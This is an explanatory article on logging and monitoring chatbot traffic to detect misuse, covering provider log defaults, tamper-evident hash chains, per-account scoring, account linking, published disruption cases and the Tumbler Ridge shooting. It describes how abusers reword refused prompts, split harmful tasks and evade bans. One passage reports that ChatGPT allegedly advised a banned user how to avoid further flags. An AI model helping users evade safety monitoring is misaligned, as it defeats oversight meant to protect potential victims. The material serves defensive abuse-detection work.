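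Logging tools can share records more easily if they use the same field names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes field names for generative AI. The field "gen_ai.input.messages", for example, holds the conversation sent to the model, including earlier tool calls and their results. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* also has fields for the conversation identifier and for errors such as timeouts. But the event that contains these fields is opt-in, so a team that installs a compatible tool and keeps the default settings may not log any text.

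The names may also change, since they are still marked "Development" in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which covers the record of each model call. Not every tool uses them, either. *OpenTelemetry Gen AI Semantic Conventions Support*, a post on Vercel's forum, points out that Vercel's AI toolkit stores the conversation under "ai.prompt.messages" instead, so other tools need an adapter to extract the text.

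### What cloud services log by default

Deployers can also use the logging built into the cloud service that hosts the model, but they usually have to turn it on. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, Amazon Bedrock's logging is off by default. Once it is on, Bedrock records the full request and response for each supported call, along with the time, the model, a request ID and the caller's identity.

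The caller in Bedrock's record is often the deployer's own server. If the imaginary chatbot made all its calls from one server under one role, all 150,000 accounts would appear as the same caller. Bedrock lets the deployer add labels to each request, which could hold the account identifier, the conversation identifier and the policy version, and it supplies the rest of the record itself.

AWS warns that the Bedrock log captures calls through only one of the service's endpoints, the addresses to which software sends requests. The log also omits requests that the deployer's own filter blocks before they reach Bedrock.

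On Google Cloud, the customer turns on logging for each model and chooses what share of requests to record. The log includes the full request and response, and the customer can add a copy in OpenTelemetry's format. For Google's Gemini models, the model version is often just "default", which wouldn't help a team tell whether an update had changed the model's behaviour. To record who used a model endpoint, customers have to enable audit logs separately, as Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* explains.

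Microsoft Azure's standard logs for OpenAI models leave out the text of requests and responses, according to Elastic's *Azure OpenAI Integration*. Microsoft's *Implement logging and monitoring for Azure OpenAI models* lists what they do include, such as the number of requests, the delay and the caller's IP address with its last part hidden. These records could reveal a sudden rise in traffic, but not whether a filter made the right decision.

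To record the text of requests and responses, the deployer can send its traffic through Azure's API Management gateway and turn on message logging. Microsoft's *Log token usage, prompts, and completions for LLM APIs* explains that requests and responses are logged as separate entries, which the deployer joins using a shared correlation ID.

Providers also keep their own logs to detect abuse. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* sets out different rules for different models. Microsoft stores a sample of a customer's traffic for human review when it finds signs of abuse. OpenAI logs nearly all use of its API, the interface that developers' software uses to call its models.

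| Service | When the provider logs text | What it may store |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, ordinary models | When a classifier detects suspicious activity | Requests |
| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" models from other companies, such as Claude Fable | Always | Requests and responses |
| Microsoft Azure | When there are signs of abuse | A sample of requests and responses |
| OpenAI API | By default, for nearly all uses | Requests, responses and classifier results |

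The first and third rows have the same weakness as a log that records only blocks. If the provider's classifier misses a violating request and nothing else looks suspicious, the provider keeps no text that could reveal the miss.

Some customers are exempt from these rules. By default, Google Cloud doesn't log requests to ordinary models for abuse monitoring if the customer has a Master Agreement, and OpenAI lets approved customers keep their content out of its logs. OpenAI also keeps no abuse log for its moderation service, so a deployer that uses the service as a filter has to save the scores itself.

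### Identifiers for end users

When a deployer builds on another company's model, each company holds only part of the evidence. The deployer knows which user account sent the request, what its filters decided and what appeared on the screen. The provider knows what its classifiers decided, but it may see only the deployer's account, not the user's. If the deployer stores the provider's request ID in its log, the two companies can at least match their records of the same exchange.

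According to Microsoft, security analysts who receive an alert first want to know who the user was, where they connected from, which application they used and when the activity started. The provider can't tell who the user was unless the deployer sends an identifier for each end user, such as OpenAI's safety identifier.

OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends this but doesn't require it. It advises deployers to hash the user's name or email address, which means converting it into a code that doesn't reveal the original. But anyone who can guess the address can hash the guess and compare the codes. A keyed hash, which also depends on a secret held by the deployer, prevents this as long as the secret doesn't leak. An internal account number is better to hash than an email address, because users can change their email address.

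The identifier has to be the same every time. OpenAI doesn't carry it over between its APIs or between sessions. If a chatbot also generates images, the deployer has to send the identifier again with each image request, or OpenAI may be unable to connect a user's images with their messages.

Leaving out identifiers can affect innocent users. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that if suspicious activity passes certain limits, OpenAI may temporarily cut off a whole organisation that doesn't send them. At the imaginary service, 150,000 accounts would lose access.

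Other companies offer similar fields. Google made user identifiers generally available for its Gemini and Veo models on 11 November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Microsoft lets deployers send a user's identifier and IP address with Azure OpenAI requests, so that Microsoft's security alerts include them. But a request still succeeds if the deployer misspells a field's name, so the deployer might not discover the mistake until it needs to trace a user. To catch such mistakes earlier, the deployer should send a known request and check what arrives.

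The identifier can also get lost at a reseller between the deployer and the provider. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, hashes the deployer's identifier again before sending it to providers that require one. Requests without an identifier all share one identity for the deployer's account, so a provider that tries to block one user may block everyone on that account.

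OpenAI can also send safety alerts to a deployer's server, so the deployer can add OpenAI's flags to its own records.

### What sampling and shortening cost

Google Cloud suggests logging a sample of requests to reduce storage costs. If the imaginary service logged a random 10%, it would keep about 10 of the day's 100 misses. An abusive account sends 20 violating requests a month, so the log would contain about 2 of them. About 12% of abusive accounts would have no violating requests in that month's log (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12).

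Random sampling also breaks up conversations. In the example, the chance of keeping all four messages before the refusal is 1 in 10,000. Sampling whole conversations would fix this, but the team would still lose 90% of the misses.

At 5 kilobytes per record, the imaginary service's 30 million records a month would take 150 gigabytes, which is cheap to store, so cost alone is a poor reason for it to keep the full text of only some records. A service with much longer conversations, or one that wants to keep less private text, could store the scores, decisions and identifiers for every request and the full text for only some. It could still count each account's flags, but it couldn't search the discarded text for unsafe content that the guardrails missed.

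Size limits cause a less obvious loss, because they affect the longest documents and the largest images rather than a random selection.

- AWS puts up to 100 kilobytes of a request or response in the log entry and stores anything larger as a separate file in Amazon S3, its storage service. A team that sets up only the other destination, CloudWatch Logs, has nowhere to put the larger items.
- Microsoft's gateway splits messages over 32 kilobytes, or roughly 5,000 words of English, into numbered pieces for the team to put back together. Messages can't exceed 2 megabytes.
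- Google Cloud doesn't record a request and response at all if together they exceed 10 megabytes.

If the team's own software shortens text, it should record the original length. Otherwise a reviewer may mark a long conversation as acceptable without realising that the end is missing.

### Protecting records from alteration

A log is weak evidence if someone could have changed it unnoticed. An employee might want to hide a mistake, and an intruder might want to remove signs of an attack. Append-only storage lets software add records but blocks it from changing or deleting them for a set period. This prevents most accidental changes and deletions, but an administrator may be able to turn the protection off.

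Chained hashes make changes detectable. The team calculates a hash for each record from the record's contents and the previous record's hash, so a change to one record affects every hash after it. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, for which nobody can practically find two different records with the same hash. A toy formula with two-digit hashes shows how the chain works:

hash = last two digits of (7 × previous hash + 3 × score in hundredths)

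For the first record, the previous hash is 0. The scores here come from the output filter, whose threshold is 0.6.

| Record | Original score | Original hash | Altered score | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 45 | 0.15 | 45 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 64 | 0.43 | 44 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 68 | 0.40 | 28 |

Suppose the service mistakenly showed a user the second response, which the filter had flagged. An employee then changes its score from 0.83 to 0.43 to make the response look like an ordinary pass. Anyone who recalculates the hash now gets 44, which doesn't match the stored 64. If the employee replaces the stored hash too, the third record no longer matches.

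Someone who controls the whole log could change a record, recalculate every later hash and leave a consistent chain. The team should therefore regularly send the latest hash to someone outside its control, such as an auditor. If the log no longer contains a hash the auditor received, someone has changed the log. This check can also detect the deletion of the last few records, which would otherwise leave a shorter chain with no errors.

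Sending the records themselves to an outside party gives stronger protection, because the recipient can restore the original. Google Cloud shares customers' requests and responses for some of Anthropic's models with Anthropic in real time, so that Anthropic can monitor for abuse. A customer who later altered its own log couldn't change Anthropic's copy, but the arrangement also gives another company a great deal of private text.

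None of these methods can detect that the software failed to write a record. A simple check is to compare the number of records with the number of requests on the provider's bill.

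## Finding abusive accounts in the logs

A filter that checks each request separately can't consider what the same user asked an hour ago or from another account. The log can supply that history if the team groups its records by account.

Persistence is the simplest pattern to find this way. Barking Iguana's *Detecting Misuse of a Public GenAI Assistant*, an exam-preparation post for developers, describes a hypothetical user who asks one forbidden question in twenty different ways until an answer comes back, then stops for a day and starts again. At the imaginary chatbot service, where the filter misses one violating request in ten, twenty tries would have an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^20) if the misses were independent. AWS's summary figures for its filters wouldn't identify this user, because they count blocks by policy type, not by user. Barking Iguana suggests searching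 the full log each night to count each user's blocked requests on each topic.

A harmful task split into harmless-looking parts is harder to find, because the logs may show no blocked requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), a report on abuse the company had stopped, describes a Russian-speaking malware developer whose direct requests the model refused. The developer then asked for pieces of code that weren't malicious in themselves and probably assembled them elsewhere. A small number of accounts kept improving the same code across conversations, which suggested a continuing project rather than occasional testing.

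To find a task split across conversations, somebody has to read the account's whole history, including the requests that no filter flagged. A fraudster might ask for a card-payment page, a reminder about an unpaid bill and a program that sends bulk text messages, each in a separate conversation. If 1% of ordinary accounts asked for each item in a given month and the requests were unrelated, only one account in a million would ask for all three. But a small online shop might well need all three, so the combination is only a reason to look more closely.

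One organisation can spread its activity over so many accounts that few of them look unusual. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or roughly 700 per account. They were collecting answers to train their own models, which is called distillation. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give well-reasoned insights. It became suspicious only because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

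### Counting flags per account

Counting flags per account works very well at the imaginary service as long as abusers don't try to hide. An ordinary account gets about one false alarm a month. An abusive account gets about 19 flags, because the filter catches 18 of its 20 violating requests and its 180 acceptable requests add 0.9 false alarms.

Suppose the team selects every account with at least eight flags in a month. If false alarms fall at random, an ordinary account has about a 1 in 109,000 chance of reaching eight, so the team would wrongly select one or two of the 148,500 ordinary accounts. It would miss only two or three of the 1,500 abusive accounts, even if their activity varied at random from month to month. Almost every selected account would be abusive, although fewer than one in six individual flags are correct.

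More careful abusers are much harder to find. The last column of this table shows accounts that send 5 violating requests a month instead of 20 and so collect between five and six flags.

| Flags needed in a month | Ordinary accounts wrongly selected | Abusive accounts found, 20 violating requests | Abusive accounts found, 5 violating requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | About 2,800 | Over 99% | 97% |
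| 6 | About 84 | Over 99% | 46% |
| 8 | 1 or 2 | Over 99% | 5% |

A limit of four would find nearly all the careful abusers, but it would also select 2,800 ordinary customers.

In practice, a filter is also likely to wrongly flag the same people month after month, such as novelists who write about murder, nurses who ask about overdoses and security researchers who ask about break-ins. If 1,500 of the ordinary accounts belong to such people and the filter wrongly flags 10% of their requests, each of them collects about 20 flags a month, one more than a typical abuser. The filter's overall false alarm rate can still be 0.5% if it flags everyone else slightly less often. The limit of eight flags would then select about 3,000 accounts, half of them innocent. Raising the limit wouldn't help, because the innocent users have as many flags as the abusers.

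In real traffic, the topic of a conversation is a poor sign of abuse. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people were using ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others were using it to run them, so a team that counted conversations about scams could easily select more potential victims than criminals. High volume is no better as a sign. In Barking Iguana's scenario, an account that processes ten times the usual amount of text belongs to a translation agency.

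### A score that adds up evidence

A better score takes account of how strong each flag is and how many requests the account sent. For each request, the team asks how much more often abusive accounts produce this result than ordinary ones do. The answer is a likelihood ratio. Adding the logarithms of these ratios gives a running log-likelihood ratio, and adding the logarithm of the starting odds turns it into a score:

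score = log₁₀(starting odds) + sum of log₁₀(probability of the result on an abusive account / probability on an ordinary account)

The ratios in this example come from the imaginary service's threshold table, where 55% of violating requests and 0.01% of acceptable ones score above 0.9.

| Filter's result | Share of an abusive account's requests | Share of an ordinary account's requests | Ratio | Points |
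|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong flag (above 0.9) | 5.5% | 0.01% | 550 | +2.74 |
| Weak flag (0.5 to 0.9) | 3.9% | 0.49% | 8 | +0.91 |
| No flag | 90.6% | 99.5% | 0.91 | −0.04 |

One account in a hundred is abusive, so the odds that an account is abusive start at 1 to 99, and its score starts at −2. A score of 0 means even odds, and +2 means 100 to 1. Here is how the score changes for an account that sends only 40 requests in a month.

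| Event | Points | Score | Chance that the account is abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the month | | −2.00 | 1% |
| 25 requests without a flag | −1.02 | −3.02 | 0.1% |
| Strong flag | +2.74 | −0.28 | 35% |
| 10 requests without a flag | −0.41 | −0.69 | 17% |
| Weak flag | +0.91 | 0.22 | 62% |
| 2 requests without a flag | −0.08 | 0.14 | 58% |
| Strong flag | +2.74 | 2.88 | 99.9% |

This account has only three flags, so it would not reach the limit of eight. Another account might send 200 requests and reach the limit with eight weak flags. But its score would be −2.6, or about a 1 in 400 chance that it is abusive, because an abuser who sent that many requests would almost certainly have set off some strong flags.

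The 99.9% figure is too high, though, because the calculation treats every request as separate evidence. A novelist who asks ten questions about the same fictional poisoning has given the team only one reason for suspicion. Counting only the strongest flag in each conversation would reduce the problem. The team can also compare an account with others that do similar work. If 1% of security researchers' requests set off strong flags, such a flag on a researcher's account should add 0.74 points instead of 2.74. The team then has to verify who is a researcher, which is one use for schemes such as Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

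A long harmless history can hide later abuse. After a year of 2,400 requests without a flag, an account's score would be about −100, and a thief who took it over could set off 36 strong flags before the odds of abuse were even. Such a takeover could easily happen. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers who used one company's stolen API key, the code that gives software access to the model, for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The team can reduce the damage by never letting the score fall below its starting value. The score then no longer converts directly into a probability, so the team has to choose the score limit by testing it on accounts that people have already reviewed.

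The score also leaves out how much harm an account could do. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, describe a separate score from 0 to 100 that Anthropic uses for this. It adds points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm and the actual or potential damage. They add the parts because multiplying them would give zero whenever one was missing. Someone who builds working malware can therefore get a high score even if nobody has found a victim.

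Guru and colleagues applied the score to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The riskiest accounts often used ordinary numbers and types of attack techniques. A state-sponsored espionage group scored the full 100 points with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The clearest marker of risk was using AI to move through a victim's network after breaking in. The 54 accounts that did this averaged 56 points, compared with 47 for all 832. Because the study covers only banned accounts, it can't show how many legitimate security testers would score just as high.

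### Linking accounts that belong together

Even a running score can miss abuse that one person spreads across several accounts. Suppose someone divides 20 violating requests a month among ten accounts, each of which also sends 198 acceptable requests. Each account gets about three flags, too few to stand out. Together the accounts get 28, while ten ordinary accounts would get about 10 and would reach 28 by chance only about twice in a million months. The abuse is therefore obvious once the team knows that the accounts are linked.

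Teams look for details that the accounts share, but every such detail can have an innocent explanation.

| What the accounts share | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Payment card | A family or company pays for several people |
| Device | Several people use one computer in a library |
| Network address | Everyone is in the same office or uses the same VPN, a service that hides a user's location |
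| Wording of prompts | Users copied a popular template |
| Hours of activity | Colleagues work the same shift |

Coincidences can create many false links because there are so many possible pairs of accounts. The imaginary service's 150,000 accounts form about 11 billion pairs. If two unrelated accounts match on some detail only once in a million pairs, the team gets about 11,000 false links. Requiring a second, independent match that is just as rare would remove nearly all of them. But details are often not independent, since colleagues may share an office network and a company card. False links can also form chains. If one account shares a card with a second, and the second shares a network with a third, software that merges all three may treat strangers as a gang.

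Investigators combine several kinds of evidence. Anthropic connected DeepSeek's accounts by their identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and used request metadata to trace them to specific researchers at the company. Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise as one operation because it used several types of account. OpenAI found a group of Korean-language accounts that were active in the same narrow periods, each apparently working on a single technical task. In another case, phishing messages had reportedly come from the email address behind a ChatGPT account. A match like that is much stronger evidence than a shared language or time zone.

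No provider sees all of a group's activity if the group uses several routes or companies. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports a warning by US agencies that the companies involved sent requests directly, through cloud services and through resellers, and switched routes automatically after a block. In one case Anthropic describes, a reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Linking accounts by network in that case could group innocent customers with the abusers. Anthropic shares technical clues with other AI companies and cloud providers, which may be able to match them with their own records.

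### Summarising conversations to find unknown patterns

Flags and links help a team find behaviour it has already thought of. To discover something new, the team needs an overview of how people use the service, but it can't read a million requests a day to get one.

*Clio* (2024) describes the system Anthropic built for this purpose. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a language model first extracts the main features of each conversation, leaving out personal details. Clio then groups similar conversations, discards small groups (for example, those with fewer than 50 conversations) and has a model write a summary of each remaining group. Finally, another model grades the summaries for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5. A few authorised employees can look at the underlying conversations if a group seems suspicious.

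Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each conversation looked harmless on its own, but when Anthropic investigated the accounts, it found a coordinated operation. In another group, many accounts used the same complicated prompt structure to produce sexually explicit role-play. Clio groups conversations by meaning, so it can find such patterns even when the wording varies too much for a simple text search.

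Clio's developers tested it on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It recovered the correct categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. That is good enough to show what most people use a service for, but it is weak evidence that Clio can find rare abuse. If Clio put 6% of the imaginary service's traffic in the wrong groups, misplaced records would outnumber violating ones by 60 to 1. A small amount of abuse could end up in a large harmless group whose summary would probably not mention it.

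The minimum group size can also hide abuse. The person with ten accounts sends 20 violating requests a month, so even if Clio grouped them all correctly, a minimum of 50 would remove them. Lowering the minimum would reveal more but would make it easier to identify individuals. *CLIOPATRA* and *CanaryBench* (2026) both test whether private details leak into such summaries, not whether the summaries are accurate. A team would do best to use such a system for search ideas, then run those searches on the individual records.

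### What investigations have uncovered

Investigators often start with something they noticed outside the logs. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, supposedly a community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI traced the posts to ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote in Russian and hid their location. The users had also made logos for a dozen Telegram channels. The institute's articles didn't come from ChatGPT, but OpenAI checked 36 of them and found 34 were copies of other people's work. The campaign looked impressive but had little influence by then. Its social media posts got few views, although the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put it at the lower end of Category Three on a six-level scale of how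 far such campaigns spread.

Some investigations of abusive accounts start with a tip from another company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a case in which a tip from Meta led to one ChatGPT account, probably in Russia, that was used to write articles about African politics. Investigators matched the account's output to Facebook pages posing as African news outlets and to articles by a "Dr Manuel Godsin". They found 53 articles with his name on them but no credible evidence that he exists. Some of the articles had appeared on mainstream African news sites, so OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category Four even though its Facebook pages had few followers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian operation discovered through a tip from WhatsApp.

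Some users have exposed their own abuse by using ChatGPT for ordinary office work. In another case from February, someone linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. According to OpenAI, the reports described a much larger effort to silence critics, with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Investigators then searched the internet and found activity that matched some of the tactics in the reports. If the log had kept only the refused request, the safeguards would have appeared completely successful.

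In an influence operation that OpenAI reported in October 2026, Russian operators used ChatGPT mostly to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The reports described a research centre in Latin America that the operators appeared to control through an invented person. OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre's local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for.

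Anthropic noticed the distillation campaigns because the volume, structure and focus of their prompts differed from normal use. It traced one campaign to MiniMax through technical details of the requests, then compared the timing with the company's public product plans. The campaign involved more than 13 million exchanges, and Anthropic detected it before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

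Attackers had already done serious damage in some of Anthropic's hacking cases. The company found several criminal groups that seemed unconnected, each with its own tools and ways of working. After comparing their methods and aims, Anthropic concluded that they were all part of one extortion operation and suspected links to the ShinyHunters collective. One group had broken into a software company and taken data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an earlier case, which involved a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company detected in mid-September 2025. The group had gone after roughly 30 targets and broken into a handful of them.

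### What the published cases leave out

These reports prove that logs can reveal abuse that no single request would show, but not how often this happens, because companies publish the cases they solved. OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks by October 2025, but nobody knows what share of the networks using its models that was. Anthropic describes its September 2026 cases as the most notable and novel rather than typical. Even the 832 accounts in the study by Guru and colleagues were only those that Anthropic had banned and knew enough about to classify.

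Trends in such data are also hard to interpret. The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of their study to 56% in the second. The researchers think attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. If Anthropic got better at finding serious attackers, the share would rise even if the attackers hadn't changed.

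Outsiders can rarely check the details. In February, OpenAI described a romance scam that seemed to be dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but those figures came from the scammers' own messages. Claims about who is responsible can be just as hard to verify. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence when it blamed people associated with Moonshot for part of a distillation campaign in September 2026. Companies have some good reasons to withhold evidence, since publishing it could help abusers see what to change, but readers then have to trust the conclusion.

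A company could use outside tips to estimate how much abuse its own system misses. Suppose a messaging service passes on details that lead to 50 scam accounts, and the company's system had already flagged 30 of them, or 60%. The system probably catches a smaller share of abuse in general, because scammers careless enough for a messaging service to notice are likely to be careless with the chatbot too.

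## What happens after an account is flagged

After an account is flagged in the logs, someone has to decide whether its owner broke the policy and what to do about it. A wrong decision can lock an honest customer out of their work or leave a dangerous person unreported.

### From flag to outcome

Software usually sorts the flags first, because there are too many for people to read. The imaginary chatbot service gets 5,895 flags a day. At two minutes each, reading them would take about 5,900 hours a month, which is full-time work for 39 people. If the software passes on only accounts with at least eight flags in a month, reviewers get about 3,000 accounts, half of them innocent. Seven people could review those at 20 minutes per account. The software also has to consider severity, since an explicit threat against a named person should reach a reviewer at once even if it is the account's only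 flag.

At OpenAI, trained reviewers then read the flagged content along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that reviewers can dismiss the case, find a violation or escalate it for closer review. They would probably clear the user who wanted a fake bank message for a staff exercise after reading the earlier messages.

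Reviewing flagged accounts prevents many wrongful bans. If the imaginary service automatically banned all 3,000 accounts, half of the bans would be wrong. If reviewers instead judge 95% of both abusers and innocent users correctly, they ban 1,425 abusers and 75 innocent users, so one ban in 20 is wrong.

A provider can warn or suspend a user before resorting to a ban. EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* (2026) describes penalties for people who ask ChatGPT for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which rise from a warning to temporary suspension to permanent removal. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat when a user fixates on violence. If that happens several times, the company may pause the account, as Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety*. Warnings make most sense for people who may not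 have known the rule, since they mainly teach a determined abuser what the service can detect.

For serious violations, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal.

| Step | Who decides | What the log must show |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic triage | Software, under rules the team wrote | Which flags counted, and how long the account waited for a reviewer |
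| Human review | A trained reviewer | Which messages the reviewer read, and which policy rule applied |
| Dismissal | The reviewer | The reason, in case the same user sets off the filter again |
| Warning, limit or suspension | Software in routine cases, otherwise a reviewer | The exact notice to the user, and what the user did next |
| Ban | A reviewer, with a second opinion in doubtful cases | The evidence, including whatever links any other banned accounts to this one |
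| Appeal | Someone who didn't make the first decision | The user's explanation, the result and the cause of any mistake |
| Report to the authorities | Senior staff, with expert advice | Who argued for and against it, the criterion they applied, and exactly what the company sent |

The people who decide on bans should not be responsible for sales. Anthropic estimated in a securities filing that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who violated its rules, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026).

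### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT account as possibly being used to further violence, and the company banned it without telling the police. OpenAI confirmed this in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

According to *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal story, about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed whether to alert Canadian police to a user who had described gun violence over several days. Management decided against it. A spokesperson said the activity hadn't met the company's threshold of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". Mother Jones (2026) writes that OpenAI later confirmed the sequence of events.

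The Tumbler Ridge shooter kept using ChatGPT through a second account after being banned. OpenAI disclosed this itself and said it had found the second account only after police named the shooter, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

The main source for what she did with her second account is Mark Follman, a Mother Jones journalist who reviewed large parts of her ChatGPT history. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) summarises his findings. ChatGPT reportedly explained to her why OpenAI had flagged the first account and advised her on how to avoid another flag. It refused some violent requests but answered others after she reworded them. Her last exchanges, on the day of the attack, were partly about when school shootings happen. Follman says OpenAI declined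 to answer his questions, including whether its systems ever flagged the second account.

On 10 February 2026, the user, who was 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educator at the local secondary school before killing herself. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities. OpenAI confirmed to Fortune (2026) that the letter was authentic. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", as Turki (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*.

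Victims and their families sued OpenAI. One suit from April alleges that its leaders knew, when they handled the account, that other people had already used ChatGPT to plan violence, according to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026). Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports that there were 37 claims by September. Eby blamed OpenAI for the latest ones because it had left mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

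The province filed its own lawsuit in San Francisco on 21 September. It alleges that OpenAI's safety staff recommended contacting the police, that the company's leaders did not act on this, and that OpenAI deactivated the account instead of permanently blocking it. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), the province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. OpenAI has asked the courts to dismiss the lawsuits.

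OpenAI argues that it has no duty to warn like that of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. It also accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively, and says ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports these arguments and adds that a judge had just refused to keep all of the conversations sealed and allowed only narrow redactions. According to McIntyre's *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI had asked for the seal in November, when it also argued that conversations with AI deserve the same constitutional protection as books and video games.

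In June 2025, software found the account and people examined it, so detection worked, and the dispute is about what happened next. A log of requests and responses isn't enough to establish whether managers overruled their staff, or why. For that, the company needs a record, made at the time, of what each person recommended, what they had read and which criterion the decision was based on.

The 1,800 refusals are evidence that the guardrails often reacted, but they also raise a question about the second account. A model can refuse a request without any filter flagging it, so a user can collect hundreds of refusals unnoticed if nobody counts them by account.

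### More reports to the police

In April 2026, OpenAI set out its rules for contacting the police. It notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others, but a user no longer has to reveal the target, means and timing of an attack before it does so. Mental health and behavioural experts advise on difficult cases. OpenAI has said that it would report the shooter's first account if it discovered the account today.

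OpenAI's reports to law enforcement have risen sharply. It made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). It had typically made 15 to 30 a year, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*. At 200 a quarter, the annual total would be 27 to 53 times as high.

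OpenAI says the reports are helping to disrupt violent plots, but as Rijo points out, it gave no breakdown by country, type of threat or outcome. The rise in reports could reflect better detection, a lower threshold, more users or all of these. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027 with figures for the second half of 2026, but has not committed to publishing particular statistics. The most useful would be the number of cases reviewers considered, the number they reported, and the number of reported cases that police found to be harmless. The company should also count the people it decided not to report who later turned out to be dangerous.

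What the company sends also matters. One of the cases OpenAI cited to support its claim involved a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says investigators received only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies.

The same gap appeared in Florida, where OpenAI reported a 25-year-old man who had described plans to kill his former girlfriend. An officer who read two months of his chats said the file contained only his messages, according to ifeng's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). Without the chatbot's replies, an investigator may not be able to tell whether a violent message was part of a story the chatbot helped set up. The police had other evidence here because the man had also sent the woman threatening messages. He pleaded guilty to three charges in August and received eight years' probation.

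### Biological weapons

In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons, and that experts later judged some of its answers dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). OpenAI told the Journal that most of the requests concerned poisons and that it reports such cases when it finds a credible real-world danger. The law did not require OpenAI to report these cases, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*.

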